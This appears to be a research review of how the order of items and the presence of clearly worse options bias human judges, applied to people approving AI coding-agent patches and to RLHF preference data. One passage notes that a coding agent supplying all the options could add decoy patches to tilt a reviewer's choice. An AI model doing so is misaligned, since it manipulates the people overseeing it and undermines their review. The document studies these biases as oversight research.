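Studies of essay marking have found effects in both directions. Hales and Tokar (1975) had college students score the same mediocre essays after either good or poor ones. The essays got significantly higher scores after the poor ones, according to *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (2017). Hughes and colleagues got similar results in the early 1980s with essays of moderate quality. Most of these early experiments used untrained markers who scored only a few essays.

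Professional markers seem to do the opposite. Attali (2011) found that raters on a large standardised test tended to give scores close to the ones they had just given, though less so after a longer interval. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* reports the same for a high-stakes English test in China, using 146,727 scores from 88 raters. A computer distributed the essays at random, and raters scored them out of 20.

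The analysis counted how many of a rater's previous nine scores were high, meaning 16 or more. An essay scored 1.8 points higher when all nine were high than when none were, but such runs were very rare. In a more typical comparison, an essay scored 0.59 points higher, or about 13% of a standard deviation, when four were high than when one was. The effect was clear for all but seven of the 88 raters. It was weaker among experienced raters and stronger among those whose scores more often disagreed with other people's.

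Some of this apparent assimilation may instead come from temporary changes in a rater's generosity. A rater who becomes generous for an hour will give high scores to ten essays in a row, even if no essay affects the next. The statistical model allows for raters who are generous throughout, but not for temporary generosity. Hales and Tokar avoided the problem by choosing the earlier essays themselves, and Radbruch and Schiprowski by using other evaluators' ratings.

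Drift is less likely to explain a result with AI outputs. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) analysed online workers' ratings of machine translations from Spanish into English. The workers rated each translation on a slider from 0 to 100, in sets of 100 that included ten deliberately degraded ones. Translations scored 0.18 standard deviations lower after a low-scoring translation than after a high-scoring one.

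When Mathur and colleagues averaged the scores of 15 workers, the difference was still 0.12. Averaging should cancel most of the drift in how generously each worker scored. But all the workers saw a given set in the same order, so which translations happened to be next to each other may have contributed to the difference.

Mathur and colleagues found reversals instead in two yes-or-no tasks, where workers judged whether one sentence followed from another or which of two events happened first. Among workers who varied their answers, the odds of giving an answer were about 17% lower in the first task and about 40% lower in the second when they had just given that same answer. Neither task involves judging how good something is, so the gambler's fallacy is a more natural explanation than contrast.

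It is unclear whether scales produce assimilation and yes-or-no questions produce reversals, because the tasks differed in other ways and the grant interviewers showed contrast on a ten-point scale. That pattern would be worrying for permission prompts. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* suggests other conditions that favour assimilation: the items look alike, the judges feel sure of themselves, and they are too tired or unmotivated to compare carefully. All of these conditions may hold for someone who has been approving machine-suggested labels all afternoon.

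### Queues that open with bad items

The closest human parallel to a queue that opens with bad AI outputs is an experiment on search results. In *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration* (Scholer, Kelly and colleagues, 2013), 82 participants judged how relevant documents were to a topic. The first 20 documents were of high, medium or low relevance, depending on the group, and another 28 followed.

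In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) report that people who had started with poor documents labelled later ones about 0.3 points higher on a four-point scale than people who had started with good ones. This is equivalent to moving three in every ten documents up a level. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) describes the earlier documents as setting a threshold for the later ones. A change in average labels fits that description, but it can't show whether people also became worse at telling good documents from poor ones.

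Even one bad document may make the next one look better. In *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015) took 400 Bing queries and chose a target document for each. One group of professional assessors judged only the targets. Two other groups first judged a different document for the same query. If they labelled that document "good" or "perfect", they tended to give the target the same label. If they labelled it "bad", they were less likely to call the target bad than assessors who had seen only the target.

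The result after bad documents is less certain than the result after good ones. Its test statistic was 8.91, compared with 80.49. The correct p-value for 8.91 is about 0.012, which is still significant by the usual standard. The paper reports 0.0028, which is the value for one degree of freedom, but the test had two.

Shokouhi and colleagues point out that good and perfect documents are both relevant, so they are more like each other than like bad ones. Their results therefore fit the idea that people assimilate similar items and contrast dissimilar ones.

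Bing's routine data fit this less well. Thomas and colleagues examined more than 300,000 labels from almost 600 judges. In sessions that opened with a "bad" label, later "bad" labels were 9% more common than usual and "perfect" labels 14% less common. Strict judges could produce the same pattern, since they are more likely to open with "bad" and to use it again.

Thomas and colleagues also found that Bing judges' scores rose by about one point an hour on a 100-point scale, while the time they spent on each label fell. The researchers suspect fatigue. If a queue opens with bad outputs and approvals later rise, some of the increase may therefore be unrelated to the bad outputs.

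### The first few items

A reviewer has little to compare the first proposal with. Wang and Pananjady (2022) studied this problem in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* by showing 240 online workers five circles of different sizes, one at a time. The workers judged where each circle ranked in size among all five, on a scale from the bottom 10% to the top 10%, and could not change earlier answers. Each of the 120 possible orders went to two workers.

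Scores for different circles were close together at the start and spread out later. The two smallest circles scored lower the later they appeared, and the largest scored somewhat higher. Early on, workers seem to have avoided extreme scores in case a more extreme circle was still to come. Wang and Pananjady describe this with a simple formula:

score = *r* / (*t* + 1)

Here *t* is the item's position and *r* is its rank from the bottom among the items so far. The first item scores 1/2 however good it is. The fourth proposal scores 4/5 if it is better than the three before it and 1/5 if it is worse than all of them. A reviewer who judged this way and approved anything above 1/2 would pass a flawed proposal simply because it came after three worse ones.

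In a second experiment, 50 workers judged ten circles. One group saw the five smallest and then the five largest, while the other saw the five largest twice. The first group gave the large circles in the second half an average score of 8.99 out of 10, and the other group gave them 6.78.

Most of this apparently huge contrast effect is what accurate workers should have produced. Workers rated where each circle stood among all ten, so the correct average for the large circles was 8 in the first group, where they were the top half, and about 5.5 in the second, where they were the whole set. Clearer evidence of bias comes from within the second group, where the same five circles averaged 7.94 on their first showing and 6.78 on their second.

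People may know how two items compare and still score them in the wrong order. In a third experiment, 50 workers saw the smallest of five circles first, then the three largest, and finally the second smallest. Afterwards, 25 correctly remembered that the last circle was bigger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had scored the two in the wrong order. Similarly, a code reviewer could know that the fifth patch is better than the first, yet have approved the first and rejected the fifth.

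Order effects in real tasks are also strongest early in a session. Among grant interviewers, the disadvantage of being interviewed right after an applicant who got a yes fell from about 10 points in the second and third interviews to about 3 in the last three. Among the more careful translation raters, the pull towards the previous score fell by about two-thirds between the first and last thirds of a set. Taking part in earlier workshops did not reduce the effect for the interviewers, so a reviewer may be just as easy to sway at the start of each new session.

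### From candidates to AI outputs

Few of these studies include anything as bad as a patch that deletes the feature it was meant to fix. The grant candidates had all finished in the top 2.5% of their school year, so even the weakest was probably a strong student. Since large gaps in quality drove the contrast effect in interviewers' ratings, an absurd AI output might have a bigger effect than a disappointing candidate. But the effect might be smaller if reviewers dismiss the output as a malfunction and don't compare other proposals with it.

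Most of the studies with clearly bad items suggest that people are more likely to approve what they see next. In the search experiments, people gave documents higher labels after seeing poor ones, and umpires tended to make the opposite call next, even after an obvious one. The machine translation study is the main exception, but its analysis combined the degraded translations with other low-scoring ones, so it doesn't show the effect of a glaring failure alone.

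A bigger difference is that job candidates don't share a source. The interview data had candidates in near-random order, so the quality of one gave no useful information about the next. But when one agent produces ten patches and the first three fail, a reviewer has good reason to distrust the fourth. The interview results therefore leave out the main reason a reviewer would become stricter. A shared source also makes the patches more alike, and interviewers showed stronger contrast effects when candidates were more alike.

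How far these numbers carry over depends on the usual approval rate. In the grant interviews, the interviewer's previous decision was already a no 63% of the time, so making it a certain no changed little. Users of Claude Code approved nearly all of its permission prompts, so a rejection is much more unusual for them. If the 5.7-point gap between following a yes and following a no applied there, Δ would be more than 5 points instead of 2.1. But approval is already so high that there may not be room for an increase of that size except on doubtful requests.

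Reviewers also have less time between items than interviewers do. Several attempts at one task can arrive within minutes, without the long breaks that weakened the effect in interviews. Grant interviewers could also change their ratings after seeing everyone, but a reviewer who lets an agent delete a database may have no chance to reconsider.

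## When does a clearly worse option change the choice between two others?

Reviewers who see several patches side by side can compare them directly, and a patch that almost nobody would pick can then change the choice between two others. Suppose a coding agent offers two ways to process payments in the web shop. Patch A is fast but fragile, and patch B is slow but robust. The agent then adds one of three further patches, C, D or E:

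| Patch | Time per payment | Simulated failures survived | Clearly worse than |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 ms | 70% | Neither |
| B | 80 ms | 95% | Neither |
| C | 80 ms | 85% | B only |
| D | 110 ms | 95% | B only |
| E | 90 ms | 10% | A and B |

One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. B dominates C, which is just as slow and less robust, but A doesn't, because C survives more failures than A. Psychologists call this one-sided relation *asymmetric dominance*, and it makes C a decoy for B.

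A developer who would never pick C should choose between A and B as if C weren't there. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) showed that people don't always do this. The result violated *regularity*, the principle that adding an option can't make people more likely to choose one of the original options, which most theories of choice had assumed. For example, if developers split evenly between A and B, and adding C changes the shares to 40% for A, 58% for B and 2% for C, the rise in B's share from 50% to 58% violates regularity.

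Under the stricter principle of *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the ratio between two options' shares stays the same whatever else is on offer, so if C took 2%, A and B would have 49% each. This principle can fail even when regularity holds. If the agent adds a near copy of B instead of C, the copy might take half of B's supporters, leaving 50% for A and 25% each for B and the copy. The ratio of A to B has then gone from 1:1 to 2:1, although neither option's share has risen.

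Huber and colleagues gave 153 business students choices among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets, each described by two numbers. In one version of the beer question, one six-pack cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, and another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. A decoy for the cheaper beer also cost $1.80 but had a rating of 40. Students picked the decoys about 2% of the time, yet adding one raised the share of the option it favoured by 9 percentage points on average. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was only 3 points, perhaps because many repeated their earlier answers.

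Patch C would probably be a weak decoy. It falls between A and B on robustness, B's strong point. Decoys in that position added only about 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Patch D is as robust as B but even slower, and decoys like it added 13 points.

D might help B by making A's speed advantage look smaller. Adding D widens the range of times, so the gap between A and B covers two-thirds of the range instead of all of it. If this is the reason, an even slower patch should help B more, but in the experiment extreme decoys did no better than moderate ones. Huber and colleagues also suggest that people may favour easy comparisons. A developer sees at once that B beats D, whereas choosing between A and B means deciding how much speed is worth, so a hurried developer may settle for B.

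Patch E is not a decoy in this sense, because both A and B dominate it. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava, in *The Attraction Effect in Perceptual Decision-Making*, explain why this matters with a tally in which each option gets a point for every rival it beats. If A and B tie with each other and only B beats the third patch, B leads by one point. If both beat it, they remain level. Their experiments with shapes fit this account. The effect appeared with stars, where the decoy lost much more clearly to one option than to the other, but not with rectangles, where the difference was smaller.

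Most obviously bad AI proposals are like E. A patch that doesn't run is worse than every patch that does, so it gives no single rival an advantage. The decoy effect therefore can't generally explain leniency after obvious failures. E could still affect the choice between A and B if people judge each difference relative to the full range of options. With E included, A's lead in speed would cover 86% of the range of times, but B's lead in robustness would cover only 29% of the range of survival rates, so adding E would lead people to favour A, the fragile patch. That prediction depends on the range explanation, and the results for extreme decoys are evidence against it.

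### Decoys among job candidates

Hiring is more like choosing between patches than buying beer is, because the person choosing has to weigh different kinds of strengths on someone else's behalf. In *Context-Dependent Selection*, Highhouse (1996) studied simulated hiring decisions in which candidates differed in their interview and promotability ratings. Both inferior candidates and *phantom* candidates, who were no longer available, influenced the choice between the others.

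Unlike an ordinary decoy, a phantom decoy is better than the option it helps, but nobody can choose it, as *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains. In code review, this could be a patch that is as robust as B and faster, but needs a library the company isn't allowed to use. The developer might then choose B as the nearest substitute, even though the patch being unavailable isn't evidence that B is better than A.

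*Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect* lists video vignettes, used by Slaughter, Sinar and Highhouse (1999), among the methods that have produced the decoy effect. This suggests that the effect can occur even when candidates aren't shown as rows of scores. In *Context effects on group-based employee selection decisions* (2006), decoys influenced both individuals and groups, but only when people knew they would have to justify how they reached their decision.

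That condition is surprising, because careful thought usually seems to weaken the effect. *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments* (Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino, 2024) reviews experiments in which decoys had more influence on people who relied on intuition or had just finished a mentally tiring task. But a decoy gives people an easy justification. "B is better than D" is true and simple to defend, even though it doesn't answer the harder question of whether B is better than A. Requiring developers to explain their choices might therefore encourage them to use this comparison.

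Decoys may also affect how much people check. Keck and Tang (2019), in *When “decoy effect” meets gender bias*, ran five experiments, some with managers who had hiring experience. For stereotypically male jobs, adding a third candidate who was clearly worse than only one of two applicants could greatly improve that applicant's chances if he was a man, but did not help if she was a woman. The extra candidate also made people more confident in their biased decisions and more likely to act without first looking for more information.

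When people review AI proposals, a clearly worse option's effect on how carefully they check may matter more than its effect on which proposal they prefer. Suppose B has a hidden fault that would charge some customers twice. If seeing that B is clearly better than D makes the developer more confident, they may skip the test that would have exposed the fault. Keck and Tang's participants were not looking for hidden faults, so their study doesn't show that reviewers behave this way, but the possibility is a reason to measure checking time and further tests in a review experiment.

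Whoever assembles the options can exploit the effect. In *The decoy effect as a covert influence tactic* (2011), 50 undergraduates and 24 executive business students had to help a preferred candidate by adding one of three inferior candidates to the list. More often than chance would predict, they chose the one that only the preferred candidate dominated. A coding agent that supplies all the patches has the same opportunity to tilt the choice, whether or not its training favours doing so.

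### Numbers, pictures and failed replications

According to *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014), decoys work best when people see options as numbers. The researchers ran 19 studies in which participants could taste, see or otherwise judge at least one feature without a number, and found no decoy effect in any of them. They also failed to reproduce the few earlier results they knew of with similarly realistic materials, though they didn't try the hiring videos.

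Two especially informative experiments changed only how the chances of winning were shown. In one, 507 people could choose a 73% chance of winning $197 or a riskier 28% chance of winning $516. The decoy, a 23% chance of winning $507, was worse than the risky gamble in both odds and prize. When people saw the chances as percentages, adding the decoy raised the risky gamble's share from 14% to 28%. When they saw them as shaded areas on a wheel, the share rose only from 24% to 26%. A second experiment with 791 people and different gambles showed the same pattern.

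Adding a low-quality decoy television raised the share of people choosing the middle set from 33% to 57% when they saw picture-quality ratings. When they saw sample images instead, the share fell from 53% to 35%, though that fall was not quite statistically significant and did not recur in a larger study. Diluted grape drink likewise seemed to make people less keen on normal grape drink. A failed patch might similarly put a developer off another patch that uses the same approach.

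Later work has mostly supported the claim that the effect is fragile. According to Kato and colleagues, Yang and Lynn (2014) tested 91 choice scenarios and found a significant effect in only 12% of them. The figure was 24% for scenarios that used only numbers and 4% for those with images or verbal descriptions.

Huber and colleagues replied in 2014 that the effect can't appear if people already have a strong preference, fail to notice which option dominates the decoy, or strongly like or dislike the decoy itself. Differences in how much people value each attribute can also hide it. This defence is plausible, but these conditions are common, so the effect matters less in practice. According to Rath and colleagues, Trendl and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid all of these conditions in a study of choices between films and still found no effect. Rath and colleagues suspect that the decoys failed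 to meet the requirement of being worse than only one of the other films.

Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic (2017), in *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization*, found good evidence in two experiments that the effect extends beyond tables of numbers to scatterplots, although a third experiment, on real datasets, was inconclusive. The effect seems to depend on how easily people can see that one option beats another. A developer could spot this in seconds from a summary of running times and test scores, but may never notice it when reading the full code of three patches. The summary makes the review easier, but it also creates the conditions in which decoys have worked best.

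### Real customers and larger sets

The largest field test found no evidence of a decoy effect. *No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options* (Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on a flight-search website that recommended the cheapest and the fastest itinerary for each trip. For some users, the site also highlighted a third itinerary as a decoy for one of the two. A decoy for the fastest flight, for example, cost at least as much and took at least as long as the fastest flight, but was still faster than the cheapest one.

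The main analysis covered 146,851 searches. About 2% of users selected the flight that the decoy was meant to help, and about 2% selected the other recommended flight. If the decoy had shifted preferences by 9 points, as decoys did among Huber's students, the figures would have been roughly 2.4% and 1.7%. The experiment was precise enough to detect a difference of that size, but could have missed a difference half as large.

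The decoy flight was also already in everyone's results, so the experiment tested the effect of highlighting it, not of adding it. Users typically had dozens of itineraries and could leave without choosing one. Developers choosing between three patches have fewer distractions, so the flight result doesn't rule out a decoy effect for them.

Kato and colleagues ran an experiment on a Japanese website where fans pay artists a monthly subscription. They emailed a random group of artists and encouraged them to add a plan that cost more than an existing one but offered the same rewards. Sales rose significantly among artists in the middle half by previous sales, but not in the top or bottom quarter. Across all artists, the increase fell just short of the usual standard for significance.

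This is weak evidence for the decoy effect. Only 4.4% of the emailed artists added such a plan, compared with 0.9% of the others, so the estimate depends on few people. The paper also reports a coefficient of 5.75 on the logarithm of sales as a rise of about 5.7%, but on an ordinary logarithmic scale it would mean a more than 300-fold rise. The direction of the result is therefore more useful than its size. Fans who want to support an artist also may not see the more expensive plan as worse.

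People may also treat a bad option as information about whoever recommended it. *The Decoy Effect and Recommendation Systems* reports a laboratory experiment in which a decoy increased demand for its target when recommendations were not personalised, but reduced it when they were. One explanation is that people expect personalised recommendations to be good, so an obviously inferior one makes the system look unreliable. Coding agents write patches for a particular request, which is closer to the personalised case, so an inferior patch might make a developer doubt the better patch beside it.

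Most decoy experiments use three options, while a coding tool can offer many more. Marini and Paglieri (2025), in *Attraction effect in crowded decision spaces*, varied the number of decoys in one experiment and the number of available options in another. The decoy effect remained significant in larger sets. Two decoys produced a stronger effect than one, but adding more weakened the effect. If code review followed the same pattern, reviewers would favour B more when a page included two slightly inferior variants of it than when it included six.

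Marini and Paglieri also found that decoys couldn't steer people towards an intermediate option when the set included compromise options. This matters because AI systems often propose a range of solutions, from a minimal fix to a complete rewrite, and a reviewer may already favour one in the middle, regardless of which options are clearly worse than others.

### Choosing a patch and approving it

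When people can pick only one option, B's share of the choices can rise only if another option's share falls, but a developer who approves or rejects each proposal can approve both A and B, or neither. Regularity and independence of irrelevant alternatives are rules about those shares, so a violation of either doesn't show that anyone's approval threshold has moved.

Whether a decoy changes approvals depends on how it works. If it only gives the developer a reason to break a tie in B's favor, they will choose B more often but won't judge it to be any better. The decoy would then have no effect when the developer approves or rejects each patch separately.

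If the decoy instead changes how much each attribute counts, it can add approvals for some reviewers and remove them for others. Suppose a developer gives A 9 out of 10 for speed and 3 for robustness, and gives B the reverse. With equal weights, both have a judged quality of 6. If the decoy draws attention to robustness and raises its weight to 0.6, B's judged quality rises to 6.6 and A's falls to 5.4. A developer with a threshold of 6.5, who would have rejected both, now approves B, while one with a threshold of 5.5, who would have approved both, now rejects A.

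Experiments in which people rate every option are more relevant here than those in which they pick one. *Social Decoys* reports seven hiring experiments with 6,312 participants in total. In the first, 773 people considered two male candidates, one warmer and the other more competent, and some also saw a third. They then rated how likely they would be to hire each candidate and said how much they would pay him.

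Across the experiments, decoys often raised people's preference for the candidate they were meant to help, relative to the rival, when that candidate went against a gender stereotype, such as a warm but less competent man. But this relative preference can also grow because the rival's rating falls, which would not lead to more approvals for the preferred candidate. Participants in the first experiment also rated the decoy before the other two candidates, so ordinary contrast with the previous rating may have contributed.

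Some later experiments in the series had no third candidate. Instead, the researchers varied how often people saw information about warmth and competence. This mimicked a decoy, and balanced exposure reduced the bias between the two candidates. This suggests that decoys work partly by directing attention to particular attributes, which could also happen when someone judges patches one at a time.

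In many tools, though, developers approve a patch by picking it. If they merge it without another check, every choice of a flawed patch is a false approval, so the decoy's effect depends on which patch it favours. In the earlier example, C raised B's share from 50% to 58% and lowered A's from 50% to 40%. If only B is flawed, C adds 8 percentage points to the rate of false approvals. If only A is flawed, C lowers the rate by 10 points.

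### When choices become training data

Companies also use people's choices to train models, so a distorted choice can affect more than the task at hand. In RLHF, developers usually fit a *reward model* to predict which outputs people prefer, then train the language model to produce outputs with high predicted rewards. The standard reward model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) showed how this assumption can make the reward model learn the opposite of what most people want.

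One study compared short answers from GPT-3.5 with more informative ones from GPT-4. When each training question had one answer of each kind, the reward model learned to favour the kind most people preferred. With one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers per question, the reward model could learn to favour GPT-3.5, even if a large majority preferred GPT-4.

Similar answers split the vote. Suppose people choose among three similar informative answers and one short answer, and the 60% who prefer informative answers pick among the three at random. Each informative answer gets 20% of the choices and the short one gets 40%. Under the standard model, this makes the short answer twice as attractive as each of the others, so it gets the higher reward. With three near copies, an informative answer gets the higher reward only if more than 75% of people prefer that style.

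In this example of near copies, nobody changes their mind, and the error comes from how the model interprets the choices. A decoy would change the choices themselves. If adding C moves people from an even split between A and B to 40% for A and 58% for B, a standard reward model trained on those choices would predict that 59% prefer B when they see only A and B, instead of the correct 50%.

Better ways of combining preferences can solve the first problem. In simulations, *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) found that a model trained with RLHF favoured the majority's choice between two options, but switched almost entirely to the other option when a third was added to the preference data. A method based on *maximal lotteries*, a voting rule that uses the majority's preference between each pair of options, favoured the majority's choice in both cases. This method wouldn't remove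 a decoy's influence if the decoy had already changed what people said they preferred.

Another approach is to model that influence directly. *DeepHalo* (2026) separates an option's appeal into the part it has on its own and the parts that depend on the other options present. A decoy effect is then a positive term added to the dominating option's appeal whenever the decoy is in the set. Developers could in principle train only on the appeal each option has on its own, but estimating it requires choices from sets that vary enough to show how each option affects the appeal of the others.

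Comparing only two outputs at a time avoids the classic decoy effect, which needs a third option. Xu and colleagues found that the vote-splitting problem is also mild with pairs. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that pairwise comparison is still the standard format, but warns that the way researchers ask for preferences may shape the answers even with pairs. It tests whether annotators notice when someone secretly swaps the answer they chose for the one they rejected.

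## After seeing an AI fail, do reviewers approve more or less of what follows?

Two experiments with AI outputs could measure distrust of a system that keeps failing, which the interview studies could not. In both experiments, people judged one system's work item by item, and the researchers controlled when the system failed.

### Three wrong suggestions at the start

Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people in the United States to check ten figures on greenhouse gas emissions. On each screen, participants saw a table from a company report and judged whether a value given "according to the AI" was correct, such as 533 tonnes for the company's "Scope 3" emissions in 2020. (Scope 3 covers a company's indirect emissions, except those from the electricity it buys.) The rules for a correct value were at the bottom of every screen.

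The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on similar tables. About half the participants, chosen at random, got three correct suggestions at the start, and the rest got three wrong ones. Everyone then judged the same seven suggestions, four wrong and three correct, in random order.

Starting with wrong suggestions made no meaningful difference. People who first saw three wrong suggestions accepted later wrong ones about as often as people who first saw three correct ones. The first group rejected slightly more of the correct suggestions, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Leaving out people who gave the same answer on all ten screens didn't change the findings. Beck and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the version published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2026.

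With nearly 1,400 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference in false approvals should be roughly two percentage points. Strong, lasting contrast or distrust would have changed false approvals after the bad start by more than that, with contrast raising them and distrust lowering them. The result therefore counts against both, at least for this task. The test is also fairly demanding, because a start with no errors differs more from a bad start than an ordinary start would.

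It is much weaker evidence about *obviously* bad proposals, because people often missed the errors:

| Error in the suggestion | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt value, such as one with two digits confused | 82% |
| Value from the wrong year or the wrong scope | About 77% |
| Value that broke the rules for a correct answer | 31% |

Almost one person in five missed even the easiest errors. Beck and colleagues don't report how many people noticed the three early errors. Assuming people caught each error independently, only 46% of the group would have noticed all three if each was as easy to catch as a value from the wrong year, and 3% if catching each one depended on knowing the rules. The paper mentions no feedback on individual answers, so anyone who missed an early error would have thought the AI had got that answer right.

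A short-lived effect could also have gone unnoticed. Only the fourth suggestion came directly after the early three, and the other six followed suggestions that were the same in both groups. If the bad start had changed approval of the fourth suggestion alone, by the 13.1 points that Radbruch and Schiprowski found among company interviewers, the average over all seven would have moved by only 1.9 points. The software didn't record the order in which each person saw the tables, so Beck and colleagues couldn't examine the fourth suggestion separately.

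The task was also poorly suited to producing a contrast effect, because a number is either right or wrong, whereas patches vary in quality. Someone who has just seen a wrong number has no obvious reason to find the next wrong number more correct. The gambler's fallacy doesn't depend on degrees of quality, but it too should mostly affect the fourth suggestion.

People's existing opinions mattered more than the first three suggestions. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. The more sceptical among them accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct ones. So distrust was associated with stricter review, but three bad suggestions weren't enough to produce it.

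Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have had firm views of AI that a few examples couldn't change, or may have checked every suggestion afresh. The instructions had already shown everyone one correct and one wrong example, so nobody had reason to start out thinking the AI was infallible. People spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later tables, which fits the second explanation. That explanation would apply less well to someone who clears a permission prompt every few seconds.

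### Silent defects after visible failures

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) used failures that were much harder to miss. They asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct on one task. On another, it contained a silent defect but passed the automatic checks. On the third, it failed visibly, because the code did not pass the checks and a comment explained the problem.

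One task was to add up what each club member owed. In the silent version, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and in the visible version, it returned an empty result. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but the code had to pass them before they could move on, so they had to repair a visible failure and could not simply reject the code.

Participants caught and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. When they missed one, they were usually confident in the code anyway: in 34 of 43 cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. On average, having just dealt with a visible failure seemed to make no difference. They caught 38.9% of the silent defects that came before the round's visible failure and 40% of those that came after it. The results looked very different once the researchers split the second group by timing:

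| Position of the silent defect | People | Defects caught |
|---|---|---|
| Before the round's visible failure | 18 | 38.9% (14 of 36) |
| Immediately after it | 12 | 50% (12 of 24) |
| After it, with a correct task in between | 6 | 9.1% (1 of 11) |

The last two rows add up to 13 of 35 tasks, or 37%, but the reported 40% would require 14, so the paper's figures are inconsistent by one task. That difference hardly affects the average, but one task is a lot in a group with only eleven. If the six people in the last row had caught two more defects, their rate would have been 27%.

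Even if every task counted as an independent trial, 1 of 11 would be compatible with a true rate from under 1% to 41%, and 12 of 24 with one from 29% to 71%. A test that treated people, not tasks, as the unit gave a p-value of 0.046. That is weak support for one of many comparisons in the paper, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

Differences between the tasks could also have produced the pattern. People caught the billing defect 75% of the time, but only 8% caught one that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. The two groups still differed after an adjustment for each task's average (p = 0.020), though each average comes from only 11 or 12 attempts. Task order is another problem, because everyone in the last row met the silent defect in the final task of a round, when they may have been tired or keen to finish, while some people in the middle row met it earlier.

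The "before" group is also an imperfect baseline. Each person went through the conditions in the same order in both rounds, so half of the tasks in that row came in the second round, after the visible failure in the first.

If the pattern held up in a larger experiment, a visible failure would make reviewers more careful with the next proposal, so Δ would be negative there, but one proposal that seemed fine would undo the benefit. That looks more like brief alertness than a revised opinion of the agent, since a single success would hardly change the estimate of a reviewer who was tallying successes and failures. Subtle flaws would also be more dangerous in pairs, because a reviewer who missed the first would think that proposal was fine and check the second less carefully.

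Fading alertness can't explain the whole pattern, because detection should then have returned to about 39%, not dropped to 9%. Either a success after a failure makes people unusually trusting, or the six people in that group were partly unlucky with their tasks. The second explanation needs fewer assumptions.

Failures that participants learned about only afterwards may have had more effect. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had performed, and many learned that they had handed over faulty code. Detection of silent defects then rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second, and the difference remained significant after adjustment for the task. Participants went beyond the required checks in about 91% of cases in both rounds, but they recognised the defect more often in the second. Practice could explain some of the improvement,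 but one participant said that the unexpected failure made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. An obvious failure gives a reviewer less reason to check more thoroughly, because the automatic checks have already caught it.

The reported results cover defects caught but not needless changes to correct code, so they can't show whether a visible failure made people better at seeing faults or just more inclined to suspect them. Beck and colleagues measured both missed faults and false alarms, and neither changed much.

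### Losing faith in a system

Research on *algorithm aversion*, people's reluctance to use an algorithm even when it outperforms a human, suggests a much stronger reaction to failure. In the best-known experiments, reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants had to forecast outcomes such as how well business school applicants would later do. Some participants first saw a statistical model make 15 forecasts, each followed by the true result. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus in the next ten rounds.

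Seeing the model forecast made people less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were. In the business-school tasks, human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's. In another task, ranking US states by number of air passengers, they had over 90% more. The 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, although 83% of them saw it outperform the human. Seeing the human forecaster's mistakes did not significantly reduce people's willingness to rely on the human.

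These participants saw the right answer after every forecast, so they couldn't miss an error as Beck's participants could. Dietvorst and colleagues also asked them to choose between forecasters, and someone who gives up on a forecaster doesn't need to find the fault in its next forecast. A developer with a queue of patches from one agent usually has no other source of patches. After a failure, the developer could reject more patches of every kind, which means a higher threshold for approval, or read each one more closely, which might improve sensitivity. They could also decide to use a different agent next month but approve the next patch as usual.

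Obvious mistakes seem to make people least willing to use a system. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, define a blatant mistake as one that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise, which is close to the definition of an obviously bad proposal. Blatant mistakes put people off more than equally wrong mistakes that were harder to spot, both with a predictive model in an estimation task and with a language model in a reasoning task. People similarly avoided another person who had made a blatant mistake, so the reaction may have little to do with machines.

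This could help explain the null result in the emissions experiment. Anyone might take a value from the wrong row of a table, so that mistake gives little reason to doubt the system's basic competence, far less than a patch that deletes the feature it was meant to repair.

The number of errors alone has a modest effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

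If the tool kept succeeding at the rate people had seen, the bid that maximised expected winnings would have been 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. Actual bids fell by 6 cents instead of 20, so people seem to have learned less from the failures than they should have. The comparison is rough because participants now had to write their own instructions for the tool and may also have doubted their own ability.

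Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to do more harm than failures on hard ones, but the difference was about a cent and not statistically significant. This doesn't contradict the findings on blatant mistakes, because the difficulty of a task doesn't determine how obvious a failure on it is.

People also react to what they think a failure implies about future performance. In seven studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers tended to avoid algorithmic advice because they assumed that algorithms, unlike people, can't learn from their mistakes. A reviewer who has just watched a coding agent read an error message and repair its own patch has less reason to assume this. The repair might even leave the reviewer more trusting than before, which would be a problem if the next patch had a subtle fault.

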